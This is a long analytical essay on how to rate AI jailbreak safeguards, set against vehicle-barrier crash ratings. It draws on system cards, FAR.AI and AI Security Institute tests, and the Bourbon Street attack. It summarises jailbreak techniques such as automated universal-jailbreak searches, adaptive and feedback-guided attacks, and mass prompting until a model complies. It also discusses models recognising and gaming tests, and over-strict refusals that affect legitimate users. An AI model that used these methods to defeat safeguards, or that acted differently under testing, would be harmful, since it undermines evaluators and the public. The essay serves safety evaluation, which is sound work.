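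OpenAI ran both kinds of attack on GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. The fixed test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used prompts that other AI models had written to break earlier GPT models. Without its outer filters, Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts and 97% to 98% of the biological ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 59% of the cyber prompts and 6% to 10% of the biological ones. The comparison exaggerates the improvement because the prompts targeted Astra's predecessors. But half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise the test.

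OpenAI then attacked the model with its safeguards in place:

- It replayed old cyber jailbreaks, and none produced a qualifying result on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.
- It tried systematic variations on established attacks, again without a successful exploit.
- It searched for new techniques and found further jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits.

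A certificate based only on the first two tests would have recorded a clean pass. The comparison is imperfect because help with developing an exploit may not produce a working exploit, and OpenAI does not say how many new jailbreaks there were. It says it has added protections against them and is still testing those protections.

Testers also got contrasting results on GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the model "held" against its fixed attacks, while the UK institute broke the cyber safeguards in every round. FAR.AI had no privileged access and ran its test just after launch, when OpenAI had already worked to block the institute's jailbreaks. Those differences may explain part of the gap, but the institute's testers could also change their approach after each failure, which FAR.AI's software could not.

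OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one chip for 80 years. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards' blocking off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%. OpenAI then added protections that lowered the figure to 0% for this one attack, which it had already studied.

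A refusal rate also conceals the effect of trying again. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that a safeguard withstands n attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts were independent, a model that refuses 91.5% of attacks would withstand ten attempts about 41% of the time and fifty about 1% of the time. Real attempts are not independent. A model that has firmly refused a request ten times may well refuse it an eleventh time, but an attacker who learns from the refusals may do better with each attempt. Testers therefore have to measure how a model's resistance declines over repeated attempts, because they can't calculate it from the refusal rate for single attempts.

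OpenAI tests its models against attackers that adjust their strategy over a conversation. It counts a model as successful only if none of n attempts gets harmful help, and plots the result against n. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers that OpenAI had not used to train it. The curve resembles the LPS 1175 grid because both let a reader look up how a product performs against an attacker with given resources.

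### Public bounties and competitions

Developers also invite the public to attack their safeguards. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's experience, public programmes bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle weaknesses that require deep technical knowledge to spot.

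A bounty programme is a poor way to rate how much effort a jailbreak takes, because people report their successes but rarely their failed attempts. Ten reports might be the result of ten people trying or ten thousand. A month without reports could mean that the safeguards are strong, or that skilled attackers had better-paid work elsewhere. To measure the effort, the organiser would have to record how many people tried, for how long and with what access.

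Competitions can at least supply attacks for comparing models. The AI Security Institute took successful attacks from a public contest it held with Gray Swan and compared each model's resistance to them with its score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model is therefore not reliably better defended, and the institute thinks the developer's investment in safeguards matters most.

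Anyone who receives jailbreak reports must also decide which are serious. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack or target it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell just before it was disclosed would have been severe. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same answer from the model would score 0.

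On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak is more severe if it is widely known and can be less severe if better public tools are available. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions work with industry partners on a common rating system, which could make bounty results from different companies easier to compare.

### Would two teams get the same result?

In these results, no two teams attacked the same version with the same access and time limit, so it is hard to say why the results disagree. Four private red-teaming companies tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI's own search found new ones. The companies could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI's testers could also read the model's reasoning and the internal policies. To meet OpenAI's strict criteria, the companies' jailbreaks had to unlock forbidden behaviour while leaving the model's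 abilities intact. Skill, access, time and criteria could each explain the difference.

Testers can disagree even without adaptive attacks. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sent Astra biological requests that it thought the safeguarded model should refuse. Astra refused 82.9% of them, well below the 97% or more it refused on OpenAI's fixed set, which tested the model without its filters. The two organisations chose different requests, and a biosecurity specialist may disagree with OpenAI about which requests a model should refuse. SecureBio also sent harmless requests, of which Astra answered 95.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99%, so part of Astra's gain came from stricter refusals that also affected legitimate users.

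Skill probably makes a bigger difference. The institute's hours are for specialists who break safeguards for a living. It expects a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one, but does not estimate how much longer. FAR.AI's expert did many times better than random search, even though the expert's choices did not adapt to the target.

Software is also changing how much an expert can do in an hour. When a model refused one request, the institute's testers had a custom program send thousands of prompts until it complied, according to The Star. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A team with such tools might report six hours for a job that would otherwise take several weeks, so reported hours need to come with a description of the tools used.

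Computing time is not a reliable measure of how strong a search for attacks was. OpenAI reports 700,000 GPU-hours for GPT-5.6 and 200,000 for one measured part of its work on Astra. The lower Astra figure does not mean a weaker search, because it leaves out the computing used by the attacking models, and OpenAI says its newer attackers are more efficient.

### From effort to an estimate of risk

Even a reliable effort figure does not tell a developer whether to release a model. The AI Security Institute recommends five steps for reaching that decision:

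1. **State the requirement.** The developer turns a rule such as "users may not carry out cyberattacks" into a claim about what the safeguards must prevent, and names the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions.
2. **Plan the safeguards.** The plan covers access to the system, behaviour within it, and upkeep.
3. **Gather evidence.** This can include attacks by experts on single layers or the whole system, fixed tests, and automated attacks. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or assess it.
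4. **Plan regular reassessment.** New jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were adequate at launch.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough.** The developer writes a justification, shares it with outside reviewers and, ideally, publishes a version with sensitive details removed.

These principles don't set a pass mark like the 25 m limit for barriers. The developer decides what counts as enough, although outsiders can criticise its reasoning.

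The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains how the safety case by Clymer and colleagues could supply a threshold. Testing every layer at once is often impractical, so the red team attacks the layers separately and combines the results into an estimate of the total effort an attacker would need. The developer enters this estimate into an "uplift model", along with evidence about what the AI can do and who might misuse it. The model estimates how many people the extra effort would deter and how much risk remains.

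A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how the estimate works. Let N be the number of people who would try to misuse the model each year, q(h) the share who would persist if success took h hours, and u the extra chance of causing serious harm that unrestricted AI help would give each of them. The expected number of additional incidents per year is

R = N × q(h) × u

Suppose 1,000 people would try and u is 1 in 5,000. With no safeguards, everyone gets through, so R is 0.2, or one extra incident every five years. If getting past the safeguards takes 100 hours and only 5% would persist, R falls to 0.01, or one extra incident a century. If someone then posts a working jailbreak online, the effort drops to an hour, 80% persist, and R rises to 0.16, nearly as high as with no safeguards.

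For this reason, the safety case requires the developer to measure risk continuously after release, for example through repeated red-teaming or a bounty programme. If the developer had set a limit of 0.02, the original safeguards would have met it, but after the leak the developer would have had to repair them or restrict access.

A red team can measure h, the hours a jailbreak takes, at least for its own members, but not q(h), the share of novices who would persist that long, since that depends on the patience of people who have not yet tried. It also cannot measure u, which depends on how hard the rest of their project is. If the estimate of q(100) is 5% but the true share is 20%, the risk is four times as high as estimated, and jailbreak testing would not reveal the mistake.

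## What a passed test can prove

A test helps a buyer only if it supports conclusions about attacks the testers did not try. A real attacker will not use the test house's truck, and few people who misuse an AI system will type exactly what a tester typed. How much a pass proves therefore depends on how the untested attacks relate to the tested ones.

### Ranking vehicle attacks by energy

Engineers can roughly rank the severity of vehicle attacks by kinetic energy. Under the current American crash standard, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Crash Testing of Vehicle Security Barriers* (2023), the supplier decides how much kinetic energy the barrier should withstand, then picks a matching vehicle and speed from a table. The code M50 means a 6,800 kg truck at 80 km/h, which carries about 1.68 MJ. A 2,270 kg pickup at 100 km/h carries 0.88 MJ, so a barrier that stops the M50 truck should easily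 stop the pickup. A barrier rated M30, for the 6,800 kg truck at 50 km/h, has been tested against only about 0.66 MJ and might not stop the pickup.

The scale is coarse. A test can earn the M30 code at any speed from 45 to 60 km/h, so one M30 crash may involve nearly 80% more energy than another. Energy also doesn't account for the vehicle's design. According to ASTM, the US State Department found that trucks of the same class gave inconsistent results because they were built on different platforms. In 2003 the department began to require very specific trucks. ASTM also warns that a barrier may respond differently if hit in a different place, and urges caution in applying results to other conditions.

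Two crashes into a steel road guardrail suggest that a vehicle's energy only partly predicts whether a barrier will stop it. According to University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Nebraska experts weigh highway safety and electric vehicles* (2024), engineers had tested the rail with cars of up to 1,090 kg and pickups of 2,270 kg. An electric Rivian pickup of more than 3,175 kg then tore through it at 97 km/h with little loss of speed. At equal speed, the Rivian carries at least 40% more energy than the earlier pickups, so this failure is not surprising. But a Tesla Model 3 lifted the rail and passed underneath. A Model 3 normally weighs less than the earlier pickups, so its low shape is a likelier explanation than its energy, although the university does not give the Tesla's speed. Guardrails and security bollards have different jobs, but a bollard's performance can also depend on where the vehicle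 hits it.

Road engineers test barriers with both light and heavy vehicles. Iowa's Department of Transportation describes tests at the 5th and 95th percentiles of vehicle weight, with speed and angle at the 85th. It calls this combination the worst practical conditions and accepts that some crashes will fall outside it. Percentiles make sense for accidents because drivers do not choose their cars to defeat a guardrail, but an attacker can choose a vehicle from outside the tested range.

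Passing one severe crash test is the strongest evidence that a barrier will withstand a milder crash when the same vehicle hits the same point at the same angle, but more slowly. It is weaker evidence for a vehicle of a different shape. A few more crash tests, for instance with a small car, can supply most of the missing evidence.

### Ranking jailbreaks by effort

No property of a jailbreak predicts whether a safeguard will stop it in the way that a vehicle's mass and speed predict whether a barrier will hold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro resisted most of MLCommons' attacks but not an old public jailbreak, and nobody could have predicted this from the length or complexity of the prompts.

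The best substitute for impact energy is the attacker's effort, measured in time, skill or money. In one respect, effort ranks safeguards more cleanly than energy ranks barriers, because a larger budget includes every smaller one, as with the tool kits in LPS 1175. A safeguard that truly resists ten hours of work must therefore also resist one hour.

Different kinds of effort are harder to compare. An expert with a day and a novice with a month can each do things the other can't. ENISA's points system for smartcards puts such attackers on one scale, but another committee might weight time and expertise differently.

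Expert effort is also a less complete test of a safeguard than impact energy is of a barrier. A bollard that stops the M50 truck has withstood the full 1.68 MJ, but a safeguard that outlasts an expert has withstood only the attacks that expert thought to try.

Another problem with measuring safeguards in money is that the cost of an attack depends on how well the attacker plans. FAR.AI estimates that an attacker who screens candidate attacks first pays far less to break Grok 4.5 than one who tests each in full, even though the safeguards are the same. A dollar figure is therefore a much less definite result than a crash test showing that a barrier stopped 1.68 MJ.

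### What 1,000 failed attacks show

Without a reliable order of severity, a tester can fall back on counting. Suppose a share p of all the attacks in a pool would work, and the tester draws n of them at random. The chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

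When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If every attack in a test fails, the statistical rule of three puts the upper bound on the share of attacks that would succeed at three divided by the number tried. After 1,000 failed attacks, the bound is 0.3%. If the true share were higher than that, all 1,000 attacks would fail less than one time in twenty.

FAR.AI drew its 1,000 random attacks from a pool of more than 100 million, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The test therefore cannot rule out 300,000 working jailbreaks with 95% confidence, though it does not show that so many exist. If 70,000 of the attacks worked, a test of this size would still find none of them about half the time.

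| Random attacks, all failed | Upper bound on the share that work | Working attacks still possible among 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |

If only one attack in the pool works, the tester would have to run 95% of the pool to have a 95% chance of catching it. FAR.AI used 40 requests per attack in its first stage. At that rate, the test would take 3.8 billion requests for each model.

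By the same arithmetic, one successful crash test would show almost nothing, because with n = 1 the upper bound on the failure rate is 95%. But the rule of three doesn't account for what engineers know about how one impact relates to another.

The rule also depends on how the tester draws the attacks. FAR.AI did not give every attack in the pool the same chance of being drawn. According to Timm and colleagues, the software spread its draws evenly over 23 core strategies (the parts of attacks that carry the harmful request) and chose the other parts at random. Some strategies probably allow more combinations than others, so the figure of 300,000 is approximate.

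The even spread also means that each strategy got only about 43 attempts. No successes in 43 attempts leaves an upper bound of about 7% on that strategy's success rate. One strategy could therefore work about once in fifteen attempts, and the others never, without contradicting the overall bound of 0.3%.

Grading errors raise the upper bound. FAR.AI's graders missed 23.6% of successful answers in the hand-checked sample. If they missed the same share at random throughout the test, even a jailbreak that always worked would pass all three stages only about two-thirds of the time, and the bound would rise from 0.3% to about 0.45%, or 450,000 attacks. The bound would be higher still for jailbreaks that only just meet the 75% threshold, since the graders would nearly always score them below it.

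Even with perfect sampling and grading, the bound would apply only to universal jailbreaks within FAR.AI's pool. It would not cover methods built from other parts or jailbreaks that unlock only one dangerous answer.

### Why the average is a poor guide

A success rate averaged over random attacks describes an attacker who chooses blindly and learns nothing. If 0.3% of attacks work, that attacker needs about 333 attempts on average. FAR.AI's expert found universal jailbreaks against the two weaker models at 12 and 26 times the random rate. An expert with the same advantage would need only about 13 to 28.

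Failed attacks are more informative when an expert chose them. None of the expert's 500 attacks worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If those 500 are typical of what the expert would choose, the rule of three puts the expert's success rate at no more than 0.6%. Nobody knows whether the expert's advantage carries over to these stronger models. But if the expert is still at least 12 times as effective as chance, no more than 0.05% of random attacks would work, or 50,000 in the pool. By the same rule, 1,000 failed random attacks would only show that the rate is no more than 0.3%.

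Feedback can help an attacker even more than experience. A lock with six dials of 20 positions each has 64 million combinations, and someone trying them in random order needs about 32 million attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right position, the same person needs at most 120. An AI system rarely gives such clear signals, but a partial answer or a change in the wording of a refusal may show that an attempt came close. The government testers who attacked Anthropic's safeguards used this kind of feedback in software that improved a weak jailbreak step by step.

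The rule of three doesn't apply when an attacker bases each attempt on the results of earlier ones, because the attempts are no longer independent. A safeguard might fail against only one of 100 million possible attacks and still be easy to break if its replies help the attacker find that one.

### Vassilev's argument against perfect guardrails

When a test finds no working jailbreaks, the safeguard may have none. However, Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (IEEE Security & Privacy, 2026) that no finite set of guardrails can block every jailbreak. His argument extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

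The argument treats prompts as strings of text of any length. A policy marks some prompts as unacceptable, and a secure system blocks those and answers the rest. The guardrails together act as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the program can verify. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because anyone can make one longer by adding harmless words.

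Vassilev then considers the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". The proof has four steps:

1. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, the statement must be true of some of them.
2. Suppose a program searches through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts the statement.
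3. This search program is short. The only part that changes with n is the number n itself, and even one million takes just 20 bits to write down. For a large enough n, the whole program has fewer than n bits.
4. If the search program ever output a prompt, that prompt would have a short program after all, and the statement about it would be false. The checker accepts only true statements, so the search never ends. The checker therefore never accepts the statement for any unacceptable prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

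A second version of the theorem limits prompts to the amount of text that a real model can take in at once.

The proof shows that for any given checker, there are truths about prompts that it cannot verify. Vassilev draws the much stronger conclusion that some harmful prompts will evade any policy. But these truths concern the length of the programs that output a prompt, which a filter does not need to know to decide whether someone is asking how to make a nerve agent. The search program also has to go through the unacceptable prompts, so the proof assumes a procedure for identifying them, and that procedure would already be the perfect filter.

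The conclusion needs a further premise, that the system must respond helpfully to open-ended language. Without that premise, there are simple counterexamples. No prompt can defeat a system whose only rule is to refuse every prompt. A model that answers only 200 approved questions, matched word for word, is equally secure and at least slightly useful.

For systems of that kind, Vassilev's discussion of ambiguity is more persuasive than the theorem. A historian, a student or a thief could ask how people break the encryption that banks use. If all three use the same words, a filter that checks only the words cannot allow the first two requests and block the third. Test results support the same conclusion, since by December 2025 the AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested.

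Testers cannot try every possible prompt. A prompt of just 100 characters, using only lower-case letters and spaces, has about 10¹⁴³ possible forms. A certificate should therefore never state that no jailbreak exists, and it would be unreasonable to expect one to. Similarly, BRE Global does not promise that a D10 door will withstand every tool forever.

The theorem does not measure how many harmful prompts get through or how long an attacker would need to find one, so it applies equally to a safeguard that lasts ten minutes and one that lasts ten years. Vassilev points out that the proof does not show attackers how to find such prompts, and that new rules can block prompts that used to work. In its announcement of June 2026, NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, continuously updating safeguards, and planning how to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.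 The aim is to make finding a new jailbreak take more resources than attackers have. An effort rating can measure progress towards that aim.

### Training on the test

MLCommons keeps its jailbreaks secret so that developers cannot train models to resist those prompts and little else. FAR.AI faced a related problem because many of its attacks came from public sources. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to be less effective because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they wrote new versions based on the same ideas.

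FAR.AI's own test could lose its value in the same way. Before publication, FAR.AI responsibly gave the developers an unredacted version of its report so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. But once a developer has trained a model on a set of attacks, those attacks are no longer a random sample of what the model might face, and the rule of three no longer applies to them. Blocking each of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks individually would cover about 0.0015% of the pool.

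A tester can avoid much of this problem by keeping the method of drawing attacks the same but drawing new attacks for each test. FAR.AI's software can already assemble new combinations. A developer could still train a model against the whole pool, but if the model then resisted new draws, it would be better defended against that kind of attack. Its resistance to attacks outside the pool would remain unknown.

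### Recognising the test

A maker might send the test lab an unusually strong bollard, but the bollard cannot become stronger because it is being tested. Software can behave differently during a test. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars ran code that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted.

An AI company could do something similar if it knew which accounts belonged to a tester, by applying stricter filters to them or having staff watch them more closely. The tester's accounts could also be restricted without any intent to cheat, because account monitoring should notice tens of thousands of harmful requests from one customer. Those restrictions might make the model look safer than it would be for someone who sends five.

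The model itself might also recognise a test, for example because the prompts resemble ones from its training. This is less of a problem for jailbreak tests than for most others, because a model that refuses anything resembling a tester's jailbreak will also refuse a criminal who uses the same one. The result is misleading when the test has features that real attacks lack, such as a standard layout or familiar wording. Testers can reduce the risk by buying access through ordinary accounts, spreading their requests out and writing some new ones. If the model does much worse on the new requests, the original score was probably too high.

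### Copying a jailbreak

Someone who breaks through a bollard with a truck gains access to one site, and the next attacker needs another truck and may face a different barrier. A jailbreak is usually just text, which its author can send to any number of people, and everyone who uses the same system faces the same safeguards.

An effort rating describes what the first attacker has to do. FAR.AI calculated that finding a universal jailbreak for the strongest models costs at least $14,200. If the finder spends that amount and shares the jailbreak with 1,000 people, the cost is $14.20 per person. The rating would be accurate for the finder but greatly overstate the protection against everyone else. ENISA's separate scores for devising an attack and repeating it would show the difference.

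A jailbreak can also work on other companies' products. Vassilev, quoted by NIST, says that when hackers find a previously unknown weakness in one system, someone usually soon exploits it in another system that shares it. Many of the attacks by FAR.AI's expert worked on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the expert did not tailor them to any model.

Copies of an AI system share the same weaknesses, so their safeguards fail together. If one bollard in a hundred has a bad weld, an attacker who picks a site at random will meet a sound bollard 99% of the time. But after a reliable jailbreak becomes public, every copy of the AI system is vulnerable to it.

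Repairs spread just as easily, at least for models that run on the developer's own computers. A developer can block a jailbreak for all users in a day, while a city with a thousand faulty bollards has to dig up each one. A widely shared jailbreak is also easier to notice. The worst jailbreak may be one that a small group keeps secret, because the developer gets no reports of it.

### Changes after the test

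A crash rating can become less relevant as vehicles change. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln reports that electric vehicles typically weigh 20% to 50% more than petrol ones. But the rating remains true. It also includes the test vehicle's mass and speed, so an owner can work out how much more energy a heavier vehicle would carry.

AI systems change much faster, and the change is in the product itself. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI began testing in the week of 29 June with the latest models from four companies. By the week of 13 July, they had newer flagship models to test from three of those companies. If a buyer had received the first results two weeks late, most of the models covered would already have been superseded.

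An update can also strengthen a safeguard in one domain and not in others, as the change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 did. Buyers have no formula for adjusting the old result, so only a new test can show how well the updated safeguard works. A certificate would therefore need rules for retesting.

### The case for fixed tests

A fixed test is still useful because a failure proves more than a pass. One reliable jailbreak shows that a system can be broken, without any assumption about random sampling or the rest of the pool. Grading mistakes could change the number of jailbreaks that FAR.AI counted against Grok 4.5 but could hardly account for all of them.

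Fixed tests also allow comparisons between models, which matter for public safety. As Timm and colleagues point out, a terrorist whom one model refuses can look for another that helps. The public may therefore be only as protected as the least protected capable model allows, and running the same attacks on every model is an inexpensive way to identify that model.

The rankings seem to reflect more than luck. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two models that passed, also withstood every attack in both sets. Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. A developer with such safeguards is likely to carry much of their protection into its next model, so a buyer can learn something about the developer from an old result, even though the exact figures no longer apply.

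Old attacks also remain relevant because people copy them. Someone without the skill to invent a jailbreak will probably search for a published one, and a test of published jailbreaks measures resistance to that person quite directly. Training a model specifically to pass such a test would still make this kind of misuse harder. For skilled attackers, a pass mainly shows that easy attacks fail, so a buyer worried about skilled attackers would also need the results of an adaptive test.

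## What happens to rated barriers and released safeguards in use

On a real street, a rated barrier protects people only if its owner chose it for the right threat, installed it as tested, left no way around it and closed it in time. A crash test cannot check any of this. Once released, AI safeguards also operate outside their test conditions, and some of their users want to get past them.

### How a site changes what a rating is worth

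Temporary barriers are the easiest for owners to set up differently from the tested configuration. They also tend to shift further on impact than permanent ones because they have no structural foundation, according to the police office NaCTSO. Even if an organiser copies the tested layout exactly, a truck may travel several metres past the barrier line and throw debris ahead of the truck. NPSA and NaCTSO therefore suggest leaving an empty zone between the barrier and the crowd.

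Even excellent bollards do little good if a vehicle can drive past them on open pavement. The rating doesn't cover this, because test houses only drive vehicles at the barrier itself. NPSA and NaCTSO set a limit of 1.2 m between solid objects, which still lets a wheelchair through, according to Frontier Pitts' *Vehicle Security Barriers within the Streetscape*.

The street also determines how fast an attacker can be going. A vehicle that starts from rest and accelerates steadily at a rate a over a distance d reaches a speed of

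v = √(2ad)

A vehicle accelerating from rest at 2 m/s² reaches 48 km/h after about 44 m and 64 km/h after about 79 m. A barrier rated at 48 km/h might therefore be adequate at the end of a short side street but not at the end of a long one. The vehicle's kinetic energy is E = mad, where m is its mass, a its acceleration and d the length of the run-up, so doubling the run-up doubles the energy. Bends, kerbs and traffic can also affect its speed, and NPSA and NaCTSO recommend that a qualified professional assess the speed before the organiser chooses a barrier.

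Gates and removable bollards also need an operator, and the same guidance warns that poor instructions or a misunderstanding can let an attacker bypass the whole scheme. In New Orleans, almost all of these problems occurred on one street.

### New Orleans, 1 January 2025

New Orleans installed movable bollards on Bourbon Street in 2017, after a truck attack in Nice killed 86 people. Reuters' *New Orleans’ planned new Bourbon Street barriers only crash-rated to 10 mph* (2025) identifies them as the HT2 Matador, a Heald product whose posts slide along tracks. Heald's *HT2 Matador Electro Mechanical Datasheet* (2024) lists a version that stopped a 7,200 kg truck travelling at 64 km/h with a penetration of 0.1 m. The Bourbon Street bollards may not have matched that version, but the product range had a good rating.

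The bollards did badly in daily use. Litter, including Mardi Gras beads, jammed the tracks, and workers had to reach into filthy water to unlock the posts. According to CNN, the security consultancy Interfor told the city in 2019 that the system did not appear to work and urged immediate repairs. Heald says the system works with basic maintenance and cleaning, which may well be true, but the bollards on Bourbon Street evidently did not get enough of either.

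When the city looked for a replacement, it put ease of use ahead of crash performance. Its engineers, Mott MacDonald, compared dozens of bollards in April 2024 and modelled how fast a Ford F-150 pickup could enter the street. The truck could reach 12 to 20 mph (19 to 32 km/h) turning in from a side street, and 50 or 70 mph driving straight in, depending on the end. The strongest class of bollards, which could stop a 6,800 kg vehicle at 30 to 50 mph, would have needed a crane or other heavy machinery to move every day. The city chose 20 kg posts that were rated to 10 mph and that one worker could lift in and out.

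Every attack that Mott MacDonald modelled was faster than that. The same pickup carries 1.44 times as much energy at 12 mph as at 10 mph, 25 times as much at 50 mph and 49 times as much at 70 mph. A person involved in the planning told Reuters that officials were mainly worried about vehicles turning in slowly, and that the posts could still slow or damage a faster one. The city had accurate information from the rating, but accepted a weak barrier because it did not think it could operate a strong one.

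Work on the replacement began in November 2024. At about 3:15 a.m. on New Year's Day, Shamsud-Din Jabbar drove an electric F-150 up to the Canal Street end of Bourbon Street, where a police SUV was blocking the road. He drove the truck, which was about 2.1 m wide, along the pavement between the SUV and a shop wall. This gap was 2.4 m wide, twice the maximum the British guidance allows. He continued for almost three blocks through the crowd before hitting a construction vehicle. The *2025 Mass Casualty Incident After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2025) from GOHSEP, Louisiana's emergency agency, reports 14 people killed and 49 injured, not including Jabbar, whom police shot dead.

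The city had other ways to stop a truck. The table draws on CNN, Reuters, NBC DFW's *New Orleans had top-of-the-line barriers to prevent car attacks* and Security Management's *Reexamining the Physical Security Failures in Bourbon Street Attack*, which summarises a reconstruction by the Washington Post.

| Measure | State during the attack | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding bollards from 2017 | Out of use during replacement | Missing |
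| New 10 mph posts | Not yet installed | Missing, and too weak for a fast truck |
| Police SUV | Parked across the road | Bypassed |
| Steel wedge barrier a few metres further on | Lying flat | Not raised |
| Archer barriers, 320 kg each, bought in 2017 | Not deployed until a day later | Not used |
| Light fencing | Mostly moved aside | Never able to stop a truck |

Jabbar's truck did not hit any raised vehicle barrier, so the attack is not evidence of whether rated products perform as their codes specify. It does show that a good rating provides little protection if the product is not in place.

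It is uncertain whether working bollards would have helped. City councillor Jean-Paul Morrell told CNN that they would not have stopped a truck taking the route along the pavement, and Reuters concluded that neither the old nor the new system would have prevented the attack. Mott MacDonald had modelled only vehicles entering by the road. The wedge barrier was more likely to have helped if raised, because surveillance footage shows the truck driving over it as it lay flat. Don Aviv, the head of Interfor, thinks that the raised barrier would probably have stopped the truck. But Jabbar might have stayed on the pavement if he had seen it up. He had filmed the street two months earlier, apparently to scout it.

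The city finished installing the 10 mph posts in February 2025. That December, the Associated Press's *National Guard arrives in New Orleans for 1st New Year’s* (2025) described officers pushing 32 steel barriers into place every night, although these too could withstand only low-speed collisions. A police captain asked for permanent gates that could stop a vehicle at 50 mph. Installing them would take 22 to 23 weeks, according to the New Orleans City Council's *Governmental Affairs Committee Meeting Summary* (2025), but the committee left the decision to the next administration. The local radio station ALT 92.3 later reported that the new mayor's office was still considering the gates and had set no date.

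CBS News' *New Orleans' Bourbon Street should be closed to traffic* reports that the consultancy Teneo, which reviewed the city's security after the attack, recommended a permanent pedestrian zone of about eight blocks. The city would then have much less need to move its barriers each night. Residents and businesses objected that they needed vehicle access, so the street's users again would not accept the most secure layout.

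A barrier also protects only the people behind it. In July 2026 a man drove a van into a crowd about 100 metres from a Pride celebration in Berlin (Faber and Sass, 2026, *Berlin Pride attack*). Even a perfect ring of barriers around the celebration would not have protected the people he hit.

### The same AI model in different products

People can often reach one AI model in several ways, such as through its developer's chatbot, a paid interface for programmers, or another company's app. Filters and account monitoring may differ between these routes, and can matter more than the model's own training. In OpenAI's test of a jailbroken GPT-5.6, turning on the safeguards' blocking prevented most of the hacking the model could otherwise do. A certificate for the version with blocking would be badly misleading about a product without it.

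Differences between the system tested and the system in use are hardest to control with open-weight models, because anyone can run a copy without the filters. A developer could earn a good rating for its own chatbot while other companies offered the same model with almost no protection. An AI safeguard rating therefore has to identify the product and settings tested, as well as the model.

### Misuse after release

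*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak AI systems for help with weapons and attack planning, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their work. Some former Boko Haram members also said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons.

These reports are good evidence that dangerous people are interested in jailbreaks, but they show little about how well particular safeguards work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not say which models the attackers used, how many requests the models refused, or whether the answers helped more than a search engine would have. After a vehicle attack, investigators can measure the gap and look up the barrier's rating, but to investigate AI misuse they would need the conversation logs, which usually only the developer has. Even the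 logs may not show what the user did with the answers.

A developer chooses which misuse cases to publish. It can describe only the misuse it noticed, and it has reason to prefer cases in which its monitoring worked. A rise in reported misuse could mean that safeguards got worse, monitoring improved, or the company gained users. Published cases cannot provide a failure rate without the number of attempts and an estimate of how many went unnoticed.

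### Moving to the weakest provider

Someone whom one AI system refuses can try another within minutes. Suppose that jailbreaking model i takes hᵢ hours, and that a harmful task requires some minimum level of ability. An attacker who can use any model faces a barrier of only

H = the smallest hᵢ among the models able to do the task

Suppose the most capable of three models takes 100 hours to jailbreak, the second takes 5 hours and the least capable takes 10 minutes. An attacker needs 10 minutes if all three can do the task, and 5 hours if only the first two can. Doubling the first model's protection to 200 hours makes a difference only for tasks that neither of the others can do.

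Strong safeguards on the most capable models are still worth having, but their benefit shrinks as weaker providers catch up. If Anthropic was right in the June 2026 dispute that weaker models could match Claude Fable 5 on the task at issue, better safeguards on Fable 5 alone would have achieved little.

Attackers can also move from one street to another, but a city that drives one away from Bourbon Street has at least protected the people there. If an AI developer drives a would-be poisoner to a competitor, it protects its own reputation, but the intended victim, who may use neither product, is no safer.

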